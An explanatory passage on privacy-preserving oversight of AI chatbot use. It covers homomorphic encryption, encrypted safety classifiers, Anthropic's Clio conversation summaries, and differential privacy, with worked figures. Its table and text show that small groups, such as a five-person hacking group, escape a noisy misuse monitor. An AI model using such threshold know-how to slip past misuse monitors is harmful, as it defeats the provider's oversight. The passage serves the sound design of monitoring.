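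Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, which would remove the need to trust the hardware with readable text. A hospital could encrypt 3 and 4, and the server could add them to get an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. In principle, a server could run a whole model this way and return an answer that only the hospital could decrypt. A related method, multi-party computation, splits the work among several companies, which could read the data only if they colluded.

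Both methods remain far too slow for large models. Anderson and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle, such as producing a digital signature. *OpenPcc* (2026) also calls cryptographic methods impractical for large language models, and cites a 2025 system called THOR, which took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens, perhaps 100 words, with a model of about 110 million parameters. If the time grew only in proportion to the model's size, a model with 100 billion parameters would take more than six days to process the same text once. Researchers are still making progress, and in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) present what they call an efficient protocol for models that anyone can download.

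Greater speed alone would not solve the oversight problem. If a safety classifier ran on encrypted text, its result would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it. Designers would have to add a way for the provider to learn the result, and the user would have to accept that arrangement.

### Summaries across many conversations

A provider can also study patterns across many conversations without showing staff any single one. Anthropic built Clio to do this, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings by converting them into numbers, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that are too small and arranges the rest into broader categories for staff to browse.

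Clio has helped Anthropic find misuse that looks harmless in a single conversation, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. But Clio has to process conversations to find such misuse, and when Anthropic launched it, customers with zero-retention agreements were excluded.

If such a tool ran in sealed hardware, a hospital could verify that only the summaries leave. Google already handles some statistics this way, and Meta has built a similar system for its on-device scam detection. A summary could still reveal something about one person. To prevent this, Clio relies on its models to leave out private details and requires a minimum group size. These precautions help but don't mathematically guarantee privacy.

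Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise to the results. Suppose a program M turns a set of records into a published result. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any group S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here P means probability and e is about 2.718. The provider chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. With ε = 1, including one person's records can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

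For example, a hospital might publish how many of its staff have asked a chatbot about depression. The true number is 13 if one nurse asked and 12 if she didn't. Before the hospital publishes the count, the software adds random noise, usually no more than one or two in either direction. A manager who had thought there was a 50% chance that the nurse asked could be at most 73% sure after seeing the published count, even if he knew whether everyone else had asked. With ε = 0.1, he would be less than 53% sure.

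The same guarantee also hides a lone attacker. Suppose a differentially private alarm goes off on 0.1% of days when nobody is attacking. With ε = 1, one attacker can raise that chance to at most about 0.27%. A better classifier can't overcome this limit, because an alarm that reliably detected one person would not be differentially private.

Small groups are also hard to detect. Suppose a provider uses a tool like Clio to count how many people raised each topic, adds noise with ε = 1 and publishes only topics whose noisy count exceeds 14.1. If each person counts towards only one topic, the chances are as follows.

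| People who raised the topic | Chance that the topic appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 80% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

A five-person hacking group would almost certainly go unnoticed, however many requests its members sent. A campaign that used thousands of fraudulent accounts could still be detected, because the software would count each account as a person. The provider could protect each request instead of each person. That would make an attacker who sent many requests easier to detect, but it would also weaken the protection of a patient who asked about the same illness every day.

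Differential privacy works much better for finding common errors. In the earlier example of twenty hospitals, a faulty update raised the expected number of errors from 20 to 40, and noise of one or two errors would barely affect that comparison. A model that checks summaries for errors could run inside the sealed area and release only the noisy total, so the provider could find the fault without seeing any patient's record.
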